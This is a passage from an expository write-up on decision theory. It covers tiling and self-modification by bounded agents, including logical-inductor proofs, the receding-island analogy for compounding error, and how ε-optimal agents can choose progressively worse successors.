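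Appel calls this a "weird tension" and does not resolve it. Part of it would disappear if the agent explored only when it expected the benefit of learning to outweigh the loss from exploring, because it would then be maximising even when it explored. But the agent that blames cosmic rays sees no point in turning left, so it would not explore where it most needs to. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random actions, as it does in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee them.

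Self-modification is especially hard to learn about by experiment, because an agent that rewrites itself might not be able to undo the change. Copying is a partial substitute. If the environment responds only to actions, the agent can find out what a rival's actions lead to by taking them itself.

### The swimmer and the receding island

Eisenstat's theorem about logical inductors covers only a fixed number of turns. Its proof extends the agent's trust in itself one turn at a time, and each extension requires more equalities between the agent's estimates. If the number of turns grows, the agent may always need more equalities than have become reliable. For example, if the agent needs one more equality each day and the nth equality takes 2ⁿ days to become reliable, then on day 1,000 it needs 1,000 equalities but only nine are reliable, and on day 1,000,000 it needs 1,000,000 but only 19 are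 reliable.

Appel compares the agent to a swimmer who could reach a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer is confident that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she isn't sure that she will keep swimming, because at any stroke she might stop for some unknown reason and drown. So she stays on the shore, although she would rather be on the island.

To see how her doubts add up, suppose the island is worth 1, the shore 0.5 and drowning 0, and she thinks each stroke has a 0.1% chance of being the one at which she stops.

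| Strokes to the island | Sum of the doubts | Chance of drowning | Value of setting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.394 | 0.606 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.632 | 0.368 |

In general, an error of ε per step adds up to at most nε over n steps. The swimmer sets out if the island is no more than 692 strokes away. With less doubt she would swim farther, but she would still stay on the shore if the island were far enough away. A program that could only swim would be worth 1 at any distance, so at 1,000 strokes she gains 0.5 by turning into it, even though she knows every stroke it would make.

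The total error stays limited if the errors shrink quickly enough or if the agent discounts later turns. For instance, with an error of 0.001 per turn and a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1.

### How forgetting breaks the chain

Eisenstat's theorem gives the traders in the logical inductor a complete record of the agent's past actions. Without this record, they might never find the statements that describe the agent's own situation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If the agent instead remembers only its last few actions and describes everything earlier as "whatever I did", the proof establishes trust over only about as many turns as the agent remembers.

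For example, the commuter remembers only the last two days and always buys a weekly rail ticket on Monday. On Sunday she considers letting her neighbour, who never buys one, choose for her from Monday to Thursday. To judge this, she asks what she would think on Friday. She would remember Wednesday and Thursday but assume that she had made Monday's choice herself, so she would believe she had a ticket and think well of taking the train. But that opinion is about a week in which she bought the ticket, so she can't use it on Sunday to judge a week in which her neighbour chose.

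Appel's later proof also describes the past in this abstract way but never relies on a self from the distant future. Appel found this suggestive but did not claim that it solved the problem of forgetting.

### Looking one step ahead

The later proof also doesn't require the swimmer to trust herself for 1,000 strokes. At each stroke, she can compare becoming the swimming program now with making one stroke herself and becoming the program afterwards. If her estimates are nearly right, waiting one stroke looks at most slightly worse than becoming the program now. Appel wrote that looking only one step ahead "feels promising" for stopping errors from compounding, but the post does not prove that it stops them.

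The errors may still accumulate because the agent faces the same comparison on every turn. If the agent really loses 0.001 with each postponement, it can lose 1 over 1,000 postponements. If errors give the agent a 0.1% chance of rewriting itself on each turn, it has a 37% chance of still being a maximiser after 1,000 turns.

### Mistakes that last

Copying has a clearer advantage when the agent misjudges a rival. Suppose the commuter thinks her neighbour's way of choosing is better, but she actually loses 0.2 per day by following it. If she copies him once and notices the mistake, she loses 0.2, whereas if she has permanently given him her key and pass, she loses 0.2 every day, a discounted total of 20 with a discount factor of 0.99. The advantage is smaller if she doesn't notice and keeps copying him, and it can disappear if the copied move is irreversible, such as selling her bicycle.

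Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much harm lasting mistakes can do. They kept the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, with discount factor γ. But they replaced the perfect optimiser with an *ε-optimiser*, whose choices may fall short of the best expected discounted utility by up to ε.

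If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from turn t onwards can be as high as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility that any agent could get. The first grows exponentially because of discounting. On turn 1, the agent counts a loss of δ from turn t onwards as only γ^(t−1) × δ. If it tolerates a loss of ε on turn 1, it may therefore accept successors that will lose ε/γ^(t−1) when turn t comes. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit grows as follows:

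| Turn | Greatest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit with a series of policies, each of which names the next as its successor. With these numbers, the first 44 policies earn 1 per turn and the rest earn 0. On turn 1, the agent values the later losses at 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within its tolerance. At turn 45, the loss is everything the agent could still have earned.

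The comparison assumes that an ε-optimiser that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best on every turn, but a fixed policy that counted turns could also start to fail on turn 45. The result therefore shows that being nearly optimal does not tile, meaning that an agent can be nearly optimal today and still choose successors that are not. The loss is only 0.1 for someone who really discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per turn. The failure is much more serious if the designers care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make planning manageable.

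Agents that optimise perfectly using slightly wrong knowledge do not deteriorate in this way, because they never choose a successor that looks worse by their own standards, and those standards stay nearly correct. For example, if the agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, its loss from any turn onwards is at most 0.2 out of 10.

Like these agents, Appel's maximiser always chooses what looks best, although its estimates change as it calculates. An exploring agent is more like an ε-optimiser. Restricting its random choices to actions would at least stop it from adopting a bad policy at random. Tětek and colleagues analyse the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will do so badly. They also ask whether an agent that understood its own limitations would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that its reasoning about those limitations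 could contain the same errors.

### Errors that average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed web document, raises similar questions about the 2025 theorem in which an updateless agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Its author is apparently Ed, the site's owner, who in *Welcome to my digital garden!* mentions studying for a PhD in mathematics and researching alignment and quantitative finance.

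The document first weakens Faith in Joint Argmax, an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "rather strong". The agent may value its unknown later choice at up to ε less than the best pair of named actions. The document correctly concludes that self-modification can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the proof uses the assumption only once and all the later steps are exact equalities. For example, the chess player who valued her unknown move at 0.77 instead of 0.80 would gain exactly 0.03 by forcing herself to make the sacrifice.

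The agent may also be unsure that its choices are coordinated or that it follows its own decision procedure. The document bounds the resulting errors. If two suppositions have the same consequences except when some condition fails, their expected utilities differ by at most the sum of the condition's probabilities of failure under each. If each probability is 2%, the difference is at most 0.04. These errors add to ε without magnifying it. In the button problem, however, the agent is 90% sure that its solo and joint choices differ, so the bound is at least $9 out of a possible $10 and is almost useless.

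The document then claims that the errors average out to zero if the agent learns in the way that Oesterheld and colleagues describe. This requires the agent to keep testing pairs of responses that it may be underrating, and the rewards from each pair to average out to the pair's true value. To show that coordination errors also average out, the document keeps the assumptions of Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness and adds three conditions for two observations, o and o′:

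- The agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to the other.
- One response to o is better than all the others, whatever the response to o′.
- The response to o with the highest true value leaves the agent unmodified.

The theorem assumes that the best response leaves the agent unmodified, which is very close to what it is supposed to prove. If no self-modification is truly better than the best alternative, an agent whose estimates approach the true values will lose its motive to modify itself.

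One version of the theorem replaces independence and the uniqueness of the best response with a weaker condition. This condition requires the agent's actual response to o to be at least as good as any other unmodified response, whatever the response to o′. The agent may then tile only in a set of situations that excludes the best overall policy. This version still assumes that the best response leaves the agent unmodified.

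Another version drops all three conditions but requires the agent to commit to exploring. It must try every pair of responses infinitely often, while the proportion of turns it spends exploring falls to zero. For example, it could explore on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The agent doesn't have to try actual self-modifications, because under Fine-Grained Fairness forcing a response is worth as much as giving it unforced. But the average payoff of each pair must stay the same over time, which excludes experiments that permanently change the agent's prospects. The document acknowledges that an agent with only one decision to make can't use this approach.

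An average of zero also allows occasional large errors. Suppose self-modification looked better by 0.5 on every square-numbered turn and no better on any other. After a million turns the average would be only 0.0005, but the agent would have had a strong motive to modify itself on 1,000 of them. Under Limited Self-Modification, each of these mistakes could force only one later response. If the agent could change itself permanently, as in the model of Tětek and colleagues, it might do so on turn 1, and the later averages would no longer apply to it.
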